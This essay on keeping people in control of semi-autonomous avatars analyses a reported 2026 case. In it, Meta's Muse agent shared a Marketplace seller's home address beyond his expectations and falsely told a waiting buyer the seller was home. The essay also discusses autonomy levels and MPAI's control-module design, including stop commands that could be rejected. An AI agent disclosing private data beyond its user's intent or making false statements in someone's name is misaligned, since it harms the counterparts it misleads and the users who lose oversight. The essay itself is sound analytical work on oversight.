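# Keeping people in control of autonomous avatars: who starts contact and who answers for what the avatar does

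## What a semi-autonomous avatar is and what it means to control one

An avatar is a representation that a person or an organisation uses to interact with others online. Some avatars have a face and body in a virtual world. Others are chat windows that show replies in a real person's style, or accounts that send messages under that person's name. An avatar is semi-autonomous when software makes some of its decisions and a human makes the rest.

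The idea of a semi-autonomous avatar comes from computer animation. "Avatar" is a Sanskrit word for the visible form that a spirit takes, and its computing sense became established after Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. In *Semi-Autonomous Avatars*, Gillies, Ballin and colleagues write that research on animated characters then followed two separate lines. Some researchers built avatars that did only what their users commanded, while others built autonomous characters that sensed a virtual environment and chose their own actions. Gillies and colleagues argued for combining the two, though many in the field thought an avatar with any independence was close to an oxymoron. Their reason was that nobody can consciously steer the constant small glances and gestures that make a figure look alive.

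By autumn 2026 the combination was a consumer product, and the software was producing words instead of gestures. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots run a large language model in a loop, so they can take further steps while the user is not looking (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Associated Press). Such an agent may write from its user's own account, so the recipient sees a familiar kind of message from a named person. One of the first widely reported failures of this arrangement involved a second-hand keyboard.

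### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day as an experiment. He was asking CA$15 for a small Logitech keyboard, and a buyer named Usman offered $10. Muse accepted, sent Usman the street address of Robb's building and agreed to a pickup.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, takes the times from a summary that Muse wrote for Robb, who posted it. Usman reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 the reply "Yep I'm here!" went out from Robb's account, but Robb was not at home and did not know that anyone was waiting. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology in Robb's name and offered another day. Usman had brought his wife and daughter,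 according to Chatbots Behaving Badly, a commentary site run by Markus Brinsa.

Robb had given Muse the building's address as a pickup location, along with pickup times and payment options, and had told it to write to buyers briefly and casually, the way a person would. Muse then asked his permission to manage the sale. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, Robb chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". He took this to mean that Muse could answer messages without asking him each time, but he still expected it to check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out his address. Grantham-Philips reports that he later learned Muse had disclosed the address because of this standing permission. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that the permission covered a reply template containing the address.

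Meta's first public response implied that the user was responsible. David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote that in similar reports the company had consistently found that the agent followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. The evidence could not yet settle the matter, and Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, rightly pointed out that Robb's screenshots alone did not prove that Muse had overstepped a permission. Meta's later review found "no breach of privacy controls", in Singleton's words, while Robb says that the company intends to make the prompt clearer. These positions are compatible because the software stayed within the permission as Meta had built it, but Robb had granted a wider permission than he realised.

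When Robb asked for an explanation, Muse's was that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies together as permission to send the address, and had never asked for his consent to that. A language model's account of its earlier conduct is written after the event, so it is weaker evidence than a review of the actual activity, but this one fits what Robb later learned from Meta.

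Muse apparently made another pricing error that day. Robb had set a minimum price for a different item, and Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press. A misread permission does not explain this error, because Robb had stated his limit, which he had not done in the keyboard sale.

Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Robb told Muse to stop sharing the address, tested the instruction with friends, and saw the address go out again. If so, an explicit prohibition from the operator failed, which would be worse than anything in the original sale. But that site is the only source for the claim. The Associated Press interviewed Robb in October and published its account two weeks after Brinsa's, with no mention of a second disclosure. Constantin also records a different instruction, which was never to agree to a pickup without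 checking first. The second disclosure is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Four decisions inside one errand

The single instruction "Sell this keyboard" contained at least four decisions, and Robb would probably have given a different answer about each if someone had asked him separately.

Answering the buyer was the least serious step. Robb had plainly authorised it, and a wrong answer about whether the keyboard was still available would have done little harm, since the next message could correct it. Accepting a price is more serious because it commits the seller, though the seller can settle much of it beforehand by setting a minimum. Sood was comfortable with an agent that answers endless availability messages or haggles within a range the user has set, but not with one that shares an address or decides when a stranger should come to the door.

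That line is sensible, because the price decision cost Robb five dollars, while the address decision gave a stranger his address, which nobody can take back. The address decision also shows how different holding information can be from disclosing it. Robb had to supply an address so that buyers could collect their purchases, but he did not expect everyone who made an offer to receive it. His building has security, and he later remarked that the outcome could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

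Telling Usman that the seller was at home differs from the other three because permission could not have put it right. The statement would have been false even if Robb had authorised Muse to make it. Robb's request for a casual, human tone may have made such a reply more likely, but he was hardly asking Muse to invent facts. The buyer bore the consequences, staying another eleven minutes because of the reply.

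Usman started the conversation with Muse by making an offer on Robb's listing, which was open to any buyer, and Muse sent the address, as Robb put it, "when the guy asked". An operator can give an avatar a contact permission, a rule for whether it may open a conversation, with whom and on what subject. If Robb had forbidden Muse to approach anyone, the evening would have gone the same way, because the acceptance, the address and the false assurance were all replies. Muse sent the apology after Usman had gone, but that was also part of the existing conversation. Limits on first contact protect people who never asked to hear from an avatar. Usman needed a different safeguard, such as an approval step (a point at which the avatar must wait for a human to say yes) before Muse sent the address.

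### Who is who

Four roles recur in cases like this one. The operator is the person or organisation that directs the avatar and can change or stop what it does. Here that was Robb, who set up the errand and later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He was also the represented person, the one whose name, account, face or voice the avatar uses. Usman was the counterpart, the party the avatar deals with. Meta was the provider, the company that builds or supplies the system.

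The operator and the represented person are often the same, as here, but they can be different people. A firm might run a sales avatar with an employee's face and voice, or an assistant might direct an agent that writes in an executive's name. In both cases, one person's reputation depends on another person's instructions. The counterpart may also be an agent. If Usman had used his own agent to find a cheap keyboard, the two avatars could have made the deal without either man knowing.

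The provider can influence a particular conversation even from a distance. Meta wrote the permission prompt, and neither option let Robb allow replies while withholding his address. Robb has accepted that the permission settings were partly to blame, and said the prompt was easy to overlook.

Some of the people affected have no role. Usman's wife and daughter waited outside the building without speaking to Muse. Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote there, whether or not they agreed.

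### From the puppet to the absent user

Avatars differ in how much their operators leave to the software. The least autonomous are like hand puppets, which do nothing unless a person moves them. The graphical chat system that Hannes Vilhjálmsson and Justine Cassell proposed in 1998, which Gillies and colleagues take as their starting point, left a little more to the software. The user typed the words, and the software added fitting glances and gestures. A more autonomous avatar can take a general instruction, such as to walk over to the door and let someone in, and work out the steps. With the most autonomous kind, the user states some preferences and leaves. Gillies and colleagues mention agents of this kind that negotiated office meetings for people who might not be present in the virtual world.

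Selling on Marketplace now covers much of the same range. Sellers can type every reply themselves. In March 2026, Meta announced tools for the site, including AI replies to buyers' inquiries (Meta, 2026). Half a year later, Muse could bargain, accept offers and make arrangements.

In the 1998 design, the human chose the words, and so made every promise and statement of fact. A badly timed glance from the avatar might make its user seem cold or inattentive. Muse chose the words itself, so its mistakes could commit Robb to a sale and mislead a buyer. An observer therefore learns more from the kind of decision an avatar makes on its own than from how much autonomy it has.

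An avatar's place on this range can also vary from task to task. Robb thought his avatar was an agent left alone for small talk and a puppet for deals and personal details, but it was left alone for all three. An avatar's scope of authority is the set of things its operator has allowed it to do without asking, and Robb and the software were working from different versions of it.

### Three questions about control

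Controlling an avatar can mean being able to start its actions, being able to change or stop them, or having to answer for them. People treat these as the same thing because, with a hand puppet or an ordinary email, one person nearly always has all three. The person who writes an email can also delete the draft, and must answer for what it says.

In the keyboard sale, Robb started the errand and Usman started the conversation, but no person started the particular acts of accepting $10 and sending the address. Robb could in principle have stopped either act by withdrawing the permission or writing to Usman himself, but this power was of little use to him because he did not know there was anything to stop. By his account, Muse first mentioned the sale to him when the buyer had already arrived, after the address had been sent.

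To control a semi-autonomous avatar, an operator therefore needs to be able to set the scope of its authority before it acts and understand what has gone into that scope. While the avatar is at work, the operator needs to learn of an action early enough to change or stop it, and the instruction to stop has to take effect. Robb had less control beforehand than he thought, and very little while the avatar was at work.

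Robb still answered for what happened that evening. His profile received the negative rating, and he made amends with Usman. Meta also answered for some of it by reviewing the activity and discussing with Robb what had gone wrong.

The person who can start and stop an agent's action is not always the person who has to answer for it. Suppose a six-year-old picks up a parent's unlocked phone and tells the family's agent to offer the car for sale. The child can start the sale and call it off a minute later by telling the agent to stop. But no sensible buyer would demand an explanation from the child, so the parent will have to give it.

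Suppose a letting agency's avatar promises the same flat to two tenants on a Friday, and a new manager takes over the office the following Monday. She could not have started or stopped the promise, because she did not yet work there. She must still explain it to both tenants and find one of them somewhere else to live.

Nobody would blame her for the double promise, but she is still accountable for it, so "answering for it" needs to be divided further. Accountability is the duty to explain an action and bear its consequences. It can come with a position, as hers does, even if the person did nothing wrong. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit for what happened, which usually depends on what they knew and were able to do. Liability is the legal form of accountability. A court or statute can require a person or company to pay, perform a promise or accept a penalty,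 sometimes without any finding of moral fault.

Robb was accountable to Usman, since the messages came from his account and Usman had no reason to think anyone else was involved. How much blame Robb deserves is less clear. He chose "Allow Always" without understanding how much it permitted, but Meta designed the prompt and Muse wrote the false assurance. Whether he owed Usman a keyboard for ten dollars is a legal question that neither the rating nor the apology settles.

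## Dividing decisions between the person and the avatar

To control a semi-autonomous avatar, an operator first has to list the decisions an encounter will involve and assign each one to a person or to the software. If the operator skips this step, the provider's default settings determine how the decisions are divided.

The software has to make some decisions even if the operator doesn't mind the effort of making them. Gillies and colleagues take their reasons from Vilhjálmsson and Cassell's criticism of the graphical chat programs of the 1990s. Users could type a line or pick a gesture from a menu, but not both at once, so the gestures lost their connection with the speech. Even with a better input device, choosing every movement would leave users little attention for the conversation. Using cameras to copy the user's movements also fails, because a person at a desk looks at the screen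 the whole time, while the avatar should look at each of its conversation partners in turn.

Cassell and Vilhjálmsson later found that when software produced an avatar's gestures, users thought it behaved more naturally and felt more in control of it than when they chose the gestures themselves. Gillies and colleagues suggest that choosing gestures overwhelmed people, and that not having to do so let them concentrate on what they were saying. However, an operator can feel in control without being in control, as Robb did before he learned what Muse had arranged.

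### Broad instructions and fixed shares

Gillies and colleagues describe two main ways to direct such an avatar. The user can give it a broad instruction, as Robb did with his keyboard, or can permanently control certain parts of its behaviour and leave the rest to the software. A broad instruction gives the user influence mostly before the encounter, while the second approach lets the user influence the avatar throughout, but only in the parts they control.

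Their own system fixes the division between user and software. The user commands the "primary" behaviour, meaning main actions such as picking up a can, and software adds "secondary" behaviour such as a glance or a scratch of the head. To coordinate the two, the designer of an action marks points at which the program may send an instruction to the module that moves the eyes. Each mark has a probability of triggering an instruction, so the avatar does not repeat itself exactly.

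In one example, the user asks only for the avatar to take a drink. The avatar looks at a can, picks it up to drink, and then glances at another avatar without turning its head. Gillies and colleagues note that this might look like an attempt to avoid the other's gaze. A movement that seems secondary to the user can still mean something to the counterpart, and here the designer who placed the mark had more influence over the movement than the user did.

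Speed is another reason to leave some decisions to software. For experiments in virtual reality, the same researchers built a character whose human operator chose recorded remarks from a menu, while software controlled its posture, gaze and distance from the participant. When the participant made a large movement, the character could shift its posture at once, whereas an operator would have reacted too late.

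The right division also depends on the user's equipment. Someone who only types might leave gestures and most of the walking to the software. Someone at a desktop computer steers the avatar with a mouse, and someone in a full tracking suit moves its body directly. Gillies and colleagues therefore recommend letting each user choose which parts of the avatar's behaviour to automate.

### A stand-in that takes over and hands back

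These designs assume that the user is present. BEAMING, a European research project on giving people the sense of being in a distant place, also had to deal with users who leave. Friedman and Hasler's *The BEAMING Proxy* describes an avatar that can continue a meeting or lecture without its "owner", the person it represents.

The proxy has three modes. In background mode the owner controls the avatar, and the software records the owner's movements for later use. In foreground mode the software controls the avatar alone. In mixed mode the owner and the software each control some aspects of the communication at the same time.

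The owner can switch modes, for example to take a phone call. The software can also switch automatically when it detects an interruption, such as the owner walking out of the tracked area, and it is meant to recognise when to give control back. Automatic switching adds an item to the operator's list, because the software then decides who makes the other decisions. Friedman and Hasler also imagine an owner who attends two events at once, with the software filling in at whichever one the owner is not focused on.

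A negotiation experiment tried a form of mixed control with eighteen participants in nine pairs, each a man and a woman. A human mediator typed her remarks, and an avatar spoke them in a synthetic voice. In three of the pairs, each participant saw an avatar of their own gender. Two of those three pairs reached agreement in time, compared with one of three in each of the other conditions, but these numbers are far too small to support a conclusion. The setup does show that controlling an avatar's words leaves other choices open, such as its gender, since the same mediator could appear as a man to one person and as a woman to another at the same time.

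### The classroom trial

*Virtual Substitute Teacher* (Friedman, Salomon and Hasler, 2013) reports a trial in which the proxy replaced Friedman in one of his classes at IDC Herzliya in Israel. His third-year communication students expected an ordinary lecture. Friedman began in a laboratory in another building, speaking in his own voice while a motion sensor passed his movements to an avatar on the classroom screen. After a few seconds he left the laboratory and the software took over. It read out a prepared text on posthumanism in a synthetic voice, with gestures from earlier recordings of Friedman.

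Students sent their questions over Twitter because the speech recognition of the time did not work well enough in a classroom. The proxy answered four of the five questions from templates, then announced that it could not answer the last one and would consult its owner. The class heard a Skype call ringing, and Friedman answered the question by smartphone on his way to the room.

The timing of the call depended on how long the talk had lasted, and the software had not assessed the question. The handover therefore only resembled escalation, in which an avatar passes a decision to a human because it cannot or may not settle it. The researchers suggest that a later version could call the owner when its speech and language components report low certainty. The trial showed that a handover to an absent lecturer could work technically, but it did not test whether software can recognise when it needs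 one.

Twenty-one students rated the proxy's realism on a scale from one to five. The median was 4 for its use of language, 3 for its voice, its content and its answers to questions, and 2 for its facial expressions, posture and arm movements. The case for semi-autonomous avatars had begun with movement, which was the weakest part of this one. The researchers attribute the low ratings to noise from the motion sensor, which had supplied both the live and the recorded gestures.

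The students were less sure whether it would be acceptable for proxies to replace real people, giving an average rating of 2.71 out of five. The seven men averaged 4.00 and the fourteen women 2.07. Yet only two students said they would rather not use a proxy, and seven suggestions were for sending one to class. These answers came from a question about the situations in which they would like a proxy or would not mind meeting one, and that wording may have encouraged favourable answers. Half the students expected to behave differently towards a proxy than towards an avatar under a person's control.

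The study had no human substitute teacher for comparison. The software could detect very little about the people it was addressing, and the researchers admit that it would not have detected if every student had left the room.

### Thirty-two ways to divide five decisions

Friedman and Hasler describe shared control in terms of the proxy's modules, the software parts that each have one function. In principle, either the software or the human can do the work of any module. For instance, a chatbot could write a reply and the owner could read it aloud. People often picture shared control as a line from full human control to full software control, but Friedman and Hasler find the line unhelpful for describing the cases in between.

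Either a human or software can fill each module, so each added module doubles the number of possible arrangements. One module gives two arrangements, two give four, and N modules give 2^N.

Suppose a charity raises money through an avatar that makes video calls. Either a person or the software must choose whom to call, choose the words, supply the voice, supply the gestures and end the conversation. These five decisions can be divided between them in 2^5, or 32, ways. In ten of these, the software makes exactly three of the decisions. The table compares two of the ten.

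| Decision | Calling a known donor | Calling from a generated list |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the partner | Human | Software |
| Choose the words | Human | Human |
| Supply the voice | Software | Software |
| Supply the gestures | Software | Software |
| End the conversation | Software | Human |

When the avatar calls a known donor, the fundraiser chooses the donor and writes what the avatar will say. The software might still cut the donor off mid-sentence, which would be rude but easy to repair with another call. When the avatar calls from a generated list, the fundraiser can end any conversation immediately, but the software may call a widow the day after her husband's funeral and disturb her before the fundraiser sees whom it has chosen.

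Both arrangements score three out of five on a scale that counts the software's decisions. Ten arrangements have that score, and the human chooses the partner in four of them and the software in six. The score therefore does not show whether a human decides whom the avatar contacts, which may be what matters most to the person contacted.

Some of the 32 possible combinations would be hard to use. If software chose the words while a human supplied the gestures, the human would have to gesture along to sentences they had not yet heard. The count also leaves out decisions that the human and the software share. Robb and his software shared the decision about price, since he set the minimum and the software was supposed to bargain above it. If the software could also make any of the five decisions subject to human approval, each decision would have three settings, for a total of 3^5, or 243, combinations.

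The result also depends on how finely the operator divides the encounter into decisions. In a conversational avatar, one language model may write everything, so "choose the words" looks like one decision. In the keyboard sale, it covered four. Listing those four separately would raise the total from five decisions to eight, and the number of ways to divide them between the person and the avatar from 32 to 256. The operator need not examine all 256, because answering one question for each of the eight decisions is enough to settle on one of them. Although modules are sensible units for an engineer who has to connect the avatar's parts, an operator needs to separate decisions by what each could do to someone.

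### Ladders of autonomy

Many accounts of automation rank it by level. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and its ten-level scale is well known. At the bottom the human does everything, and at the top the computer acts alone and decides whether to tell the human at all. In between, the computer may need the human's approval before it acts, or may act unless the human stops it in time.

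*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of a simulated control task, contrasts intermediate levels of automation with the older habit of assigning each task wholly to a human or a machine. Researchers hoped that sharing a task would keep operators involved and aware of what the system was doing. A ladder of automation levels suits this kind of work fairly well, because an underwater arm has a task to perform and deals with no one who might object to being approached.

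*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by what the user does. It calls the user an "operator" only at the lowest level, so Robb would not count as one by that definition.

| Level | User's role | Control that the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and starts or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Can take control and hand it back, and can see progress |
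| 3 | Consultant | Can give detailed feedback as well as simple approvals |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and can set conditions for asking |
| 5 | Observer | Has an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision and still have few ways to cause harm. An avatar's operator can therefore limit what the software has access to as well as how independently it acts. For example, software that has never received a home address cannot disclose it at any level of autonomy.

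The table also shows that moving up the ladder changes which powers the person has, rather than steadily reducing a single power. A collaborator can take over the work directly, but a consultant may only be able to request changes by message. An observer can stop everything but cannot make corrections.

Feng and colleagues identify two unsolved problems at the approver's level. Users may lose interest and approve actions without considering them, and the agent may not recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The keyboard sale is an example of the second problem.

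Feng and colleagues also propose a test for assigning levels. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses a chosen success rate, a user gets more involved each round, first approving or rejecting its actions, then offering advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least involvement that produces success determines the level. The test measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, which can differ from how much supervision it ought to have. If success meant only selling the keyboard, an avatar that sent the seller's address to every bidder might still be rated level 5.

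Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose levels of autonomy for personal agents that represent their users over long periods. At L0, the software automates fragments of a job, and the human still takes part in both the work and the decisions. At L1, the software carries out longer tasks, but the human makes the key decisions. At L2, the software takes over routine decisions, and the human intervenes at a few checkpoints. At L3, the software runs everything within an agreed domain, and the human mainly audits the results, settles disputes and changes the policy. They describe Muse, OpenAI's dots and similar products of 2026 as moving from L1 to L2.

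Their levels avoid some of the problems of a single scale because the same avatar can work at L3 in one domain and L1 in another. In their example, an avatar acts for a project manager when engineers find a serious defect on the day of a product launch. The avatar may postpone the internal launch and notify the teams concerned, but it may not overrule the engineers or change a promise to a customer on the sales team's behalf, since those decisions belong to other people. The example divides decisions by who has the authority to make them, which is more useful to an operator than an overall level.

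The domains still have to be narrow. If "selling things on Marketplace" is one domain, small talk, prices and the home address all get the same level, and Robb's problem returns. Once each domain covers a single decision, the ladder has become a list of decisions with a level beside each one.

### Scoring the burden of oversight

Wu and colleagues also want to measure whether an avatar is worth the supervision it requires. An agent may save its user the work of writing a report, for example, and then take up the saved time with questions and corrections. Their Agentic Oversight Index, or AOI, is

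AOI = U − λP.

U is the net value the avatar delivers. To calculate it, Wu and colleagues subtract the cost of computing and tools from the value of the results to the user, divide by a reference amount suited to the task, and apply the hyperbolic tangent, which compresses any number into the range between −1 and 1. P is the burden of human oversight. Their suggested version combines how often the human intervenes, how long supervision takes, how difficult the decisions are and how much accountability or auditing work remains. They divide the total by the burden of doing the task without an avatar, so P is 0 if the human does nothing, 1 if the avatar saves no effort, and above 1 if the avatar makes more work than it saves. The weight λ sets how much each unit of burden counts against the value.

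They subtract the burden rather than divide by it because a ratio would become infinite when P reached zero. A ratio would also give a better score to a harmful avatar that needed a lot of attention, since dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero.

Suppose two avatars handle a landlord's correspondence and λ is 0.5. One rarely consults the landlord and has U = 0.6 and P = 0.4, so its index is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40. The other consults him often and writes better letters, with U = 0.7 and P = 0.7, so its index is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. The avatar that asks less scores higher, although its work is worth less. If λ were below one third, the avatar that asks more would score higher, and an evaluator who considers careful supervision little burden could reasonably choose such a weight.

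One objection to this index is that users can improve the score by no longer checking. If the landlord stops reading the letters from the avatar that consults him often, P might fall from 0.7 to 0.1. With U unchanged, the index would rise from 0.35 to 0.65, although the avatar is no better than before.

In principle, a careless user should end up with a lower score, because unchecked letters will contain more errors and errors reduce the value of the results, which lowers U. But in this example, U would have to fall below 0.40 before the landlord's neglect lowered the index at all. Errors also can't lower U until someone finds them, and the landlord, who is the person most likely to do so, is no longer checking the letters.

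U measures value to the user, so some errors would not lower it even if everyone knew about them. The time Robb spent making amends could count towards P as accountability work, but the formula counts Usman's wasted evening only through any trouble it caused Robb.

The formula also barely distinguishes between very large losses. U cannot go below −1, and a net loss of three times the reference amount already brings it to about −0.995, so a loss ten times larger lowers it very little. With λ at 0.5, the difference between those two losses counts for about as much as one hundredth of the effort of doing the task by hand. Wu and colleagues left P without an upper limit so that an agent creating enormous amounts of work would score worse than a mediocre one. The same reasoning applies to an agent that causes enormous losses, but their formula limits how much those losses can lower U.

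The other defence is that users keep the authority to change their goals and revoke the delegation at every level, including L3. This condition is important, but the index does not measure it. An avatar that stops on command and one that ignores the command receive the same score if their U and P are equal. Revoking a permission also cannot take back an address the avatar has already shared, and a user has to check on the avatar to know that revocation is necessary, which raises P. An evaluator could address part of the problem by having someone other than the user audit a sample of the avatar's messages, so that errors lower U even when the user has stopped reading. The evaluator could also test separately whether the avatar stops when told to.

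## Keeping control of an avatar built from several AI modules

Whether an avatar stops when its operator tells it to depends on which module receives the command and what that module can hold back. The Autonomous User Architecture, a published design for avatars that move and talk to people in virtual worlds, covers both points in detail. It comes from MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence), a non-profit standards body in Geneva.

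### An unfinished standard

The architecture is still a draft. MPAI (2025) began the project by inviting members and outsiders to submit technologies for it. The project page included a tentative specification as an example of what MPAI hoped for, with a disclaimer that it was "NOT an MPAI Technical Specification". By November 2026 the text had the title of a finished specification, version 1.0. But the architecture is not among the 21 projects and standards listed in the release from MPAI's latest General Assembly, the 74th (MPAI, 2026), and no release since July announces its publication.

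The design also depends on two other documents. One defines the virtual worlds and the actions possible in them, and MPAI (2026) published its version 2.2 as a standard in July. The other describes the framework that runs the modules, and its version 3.0 was still open for comments then.

In the April 2026 text, MPAI's architecture had ten modules, which queried a language model four times in a fixed order. By early November it had eight main modules, and the language model could query several of the others while generating a response.

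The most important change for control concerns the avatar's body. According to one passage in the April text, the module that forms the avatar carried out its movements in the virtual world. According to another, it returned the finished avatar to a control module. The November text gives final control to the control module and adds a rule that nothing leaves the avatar unless that module authorizes it. MPAI edited some pages again later that month, and the new wording is not always consistent with the old.

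### A human behind every process

The programs that act in these virtual worlds are called processes, and a process that represents a human is a "user". MPAI calls it an H-User if a human controls it directly, and an A-User if the software has a lot of freedom, up to complete autonomy. For example, an avatar that greets visitors while its operator sleeps would be an A-User. The user it interacts with can be of either kind.

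Every process, however autonomous, works under the responsibility of a human. MPAI's *Use Cases and Functional Requirements* (2025) includes this in its definition of an A-User, which operates "autonomously under the responsibility of a human". *A Walk inside the Autonomous User*, a plain-language guide to the tentative version, calls this human the avatar's "owner" and lets them override, adjust or steer it, so the role is close to an operator's.

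The rule gives counterparts some protection because it requires every avatar to belong to someone. But the architecture does not specify whether "responsibility" means accountability, blame or legal liability, which can fall on different people. More than one human may also be involved. According to *A Walk inside the Autonomous User*, a process can ask another process to act on its behalf if both have the necessary rights. If an avatar asks a building's entry system to open a door, one human is responsible for the avatar and another may be responsible for the entry system. The rule does not divide responsibility between them.

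### "Go and open the doors"

MPAI illustrates the design with an operator who tells an avatar to "go and open the doors". Two pieces of software work alongside the modules, and neither chooses what the avatar does. An interface program exchanges commands, sound and images with the operator and the virtual world. A runtime, which MPAI calls the Controller, starts and stops the modules and carries data between them.

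The interface picks up the operator's speech, and the runtime turns it into a formal command for the control module. A perception module also receives the speech, describes the space around the avatar, and makes a first estimate of what the speaker feels and wants. A prompt module combines these results with the interaction history and passes them to the language model.

The language model determines what the avatar will say and do. Before it produces a response, it can query three other modules. One supplies rules and facts about the setting, including whether a particular action is possible. Another refines the estimate of the other party's state, and a third identifies the manner the avatar should adopt. In the example, the final response consists of the word "OK" and two actions, "move to the door" and "open the door".

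This response goes only to the formation module, which produces the avatar's voice, face and movements. Moving to the door involves the avatar's own body, so the module animates it. Opening the door changes something else in the virtual world, so the formation module passes that action unchanged to the control module, along with the finished avatar.

The control module then either approves the output or stops the avatar. If it approves, the runtime and the interface deliver the speech and animation and send the door action to the virtual world, which returns the result. The control module can also delay the door action until the avatar's hand is on the handle. Checking this late wastes the formation module's work if the control module stops the avatar, but it lets the control module inspect the finished output instead of a plan.

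The operator receives an answer as soon as the control module has decided how to handle the command, so "Accepted" may arrive while the doors are still shut.

Some behaviour is needed before the language model can respond, so the formation module produces glances, changes of posture and small acknowledgements from results that are already available, under the control module's supervision. Gillies and colleagues made much the same division between main actions and secondary behaviour.

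### What each module may not do

The design separates deciding on an action from carrying it out. In the table, the names in brackets are those that MPAI uses.

| Module | Its job | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (Context Description) | Describes the scene and estimates the other party's state | Use the reasoning language model for this, because it must work in real time |
| Prompt (Prompt Creation) | Assembles the prompt | Interpret the scene, reason about it or choose behaviour |
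| Language model (Basic Knowledge) | Decides what to say and do | Perform any action in the virtual world, or give its final response to any module except formation |
| Setting (Domain Access) | Supplies rules and facts about the setting | Change other modules' descriptions of the scene or the other party |
| Other party's state (User State Refinement) | Refines the first estimate | Store its authoritative estimate without the control module's permission |
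| Personality (Personality Alignment) | Sets the avatar's manner | Fetch personality profiles from the virtual world without the control module's permission |
| Formation (A-User Formation) | Produces voice, face and movement | Reason, or send anything directly to the virtual world |
| Control (A-User Control) | Sets goals and limits, and passes or stops the output | Dictate the conclusions of the modules that reason |

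Under the last restriction, a request from the control module is binding on the goal but only advisory on the conclusion. For example, if a door in the virtual world won't open because the avatar lacks the right to enter, the control module can send the language model a correction that includes the reason. The language model then reports whether it adopted the correction fully, partly or not at all. It must accept the goal but can keep its own conclusion about how to reach it, although the control module can still block the result.

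This separation prevents a language model from opening a door on its own if it wrongly selects that action. It also lets a developer replace a faulty module without rebuilding the avatar, because MPAI standardises what modules do and how they connect but leaves the choice of AI models to whoever builds the modules.

N modules can be divided between a human and software in 2^N ways. This design assigns every module to software, while the human stays outside and issues commands.

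### Commands and answers

The operator can start or stop the avatar's activity, allow or deny an action, settle an escalation, and change the level of autonomy or the constraints. MPAI defines seven types of command for this: instruct, confirm, override, escalate, pause, resume and terminate. "Go and open the doors", for example, is an instruct command.

The control module must answer every command in one of four ways: accepted, rejected, escalated or ignored. Even "ignored" is useful, because the operator learns that the command will have no effect. However, the definition makes no exception for commands to pause or terminate, so a control module could reject a command to stop and still follow the required format. Some refusals would be sensible, for example if the command came from someone with no authority over the avatar. But an operator who relies on being able to stop the avatar needs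 a guarantee, and this format does not provide one. A developer could add a separate off switch that works through the runtime, which can already stop the modules.

The control module also needs to identify who is giving the order. A command may carry a credential and the identity of its issuer, but MPAI makes both optional. A separate metadata block can cover authorisation, and the written requirements call for it, but the list of properties does not mark it as required. If a developer treated all of these as optional, a child using a parent's phone could command the avatar just as the parent can.

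When the control module cannot resolve a conflict, such as a refusal by the virtual world, it escalates it to the human. After a refusal, the module may first try sending a correction to the language model.

An escalation rule like this helps only if the software detects a conflict. The keyboard sale probably involved no conflict, since Robb's standing permission and his reply template both supported sending the address. MPAI's rule would therefore not have required a control module to ask him.

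### Records that identify the module

The avatar keeps data between sessions in what MPAI calls its private storage. The storage can hold snapshots of scenes, evidence about the people the avatar has met, fragments of its personality, the history of its interactions, and the results of its actions in the virtual world.

The runtime ties each module's own storage access to that module's identity. Whenever a module writes something, the runtime stamps it with the avatar, the module and the time. Because modules do not produce the stamps themselves, a faulty language model could not file its output under the formation module's name.

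The control module sets the rules for who may write data, who may read it and how long it is kept. In April the control module also enforced these rules, but by November the storage enforced them by refusing any access they did not allow. A module can make the rules for its own data stricter but not looser.

Even so, the control module has much influence over the evidence of its own conduct. It records the avatar's actions in the virtual world and selects which categories of data the avatar keeps. The language model may record its reasoning only with authorisation, so a log could show that a door opened without showing why the language model selected that door. An operator who might later have to explain the avatar's behaviour should decide what the avatar will record before it starts work.

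Suppose an avatar opens a neighbour's door by mistake. The records might show that the perception module mislabelled the door, that the language model chose a reasonable action based on that label, and that the control module allowed the action. An engineer would then know which module to repair, which could save a lot of time if the modules came from several companies.

The neighbour wants to know who will explain what happened and pay for any damage, but the stamp names a piece of software. Several people could have contributed to the software's error. One company may have trained the perception module, and another may have combined it with the other modules without testing it on similar doors. The operator may have given a vague instruction, or a colleague may have raised the level of autonomy the day before. Sometimes no module is at fault, as may have happened with the keyboard sale.

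Records of commands are more helpful, since they can identify the issuer. But the issuer field is optional, and MPAI allows the issuer to be a "human or system". If a scheduling program sent the command to open the doors, the record would identify another piece of software, not a person. The rule that every process has a responsible human at least gives the neighbour someone to approach, but the module's stamp does not show whether that person deserves blame.

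### What the control module's agreement is worth

The control module is, in MPAI's words, "the only interface between the A-User and the M-Instance", meaning the virtual world. This is an advantage because a developer who wants to block, delay or log what the avatar does can put the check in one place, and the language model has no other route to the virtual world.

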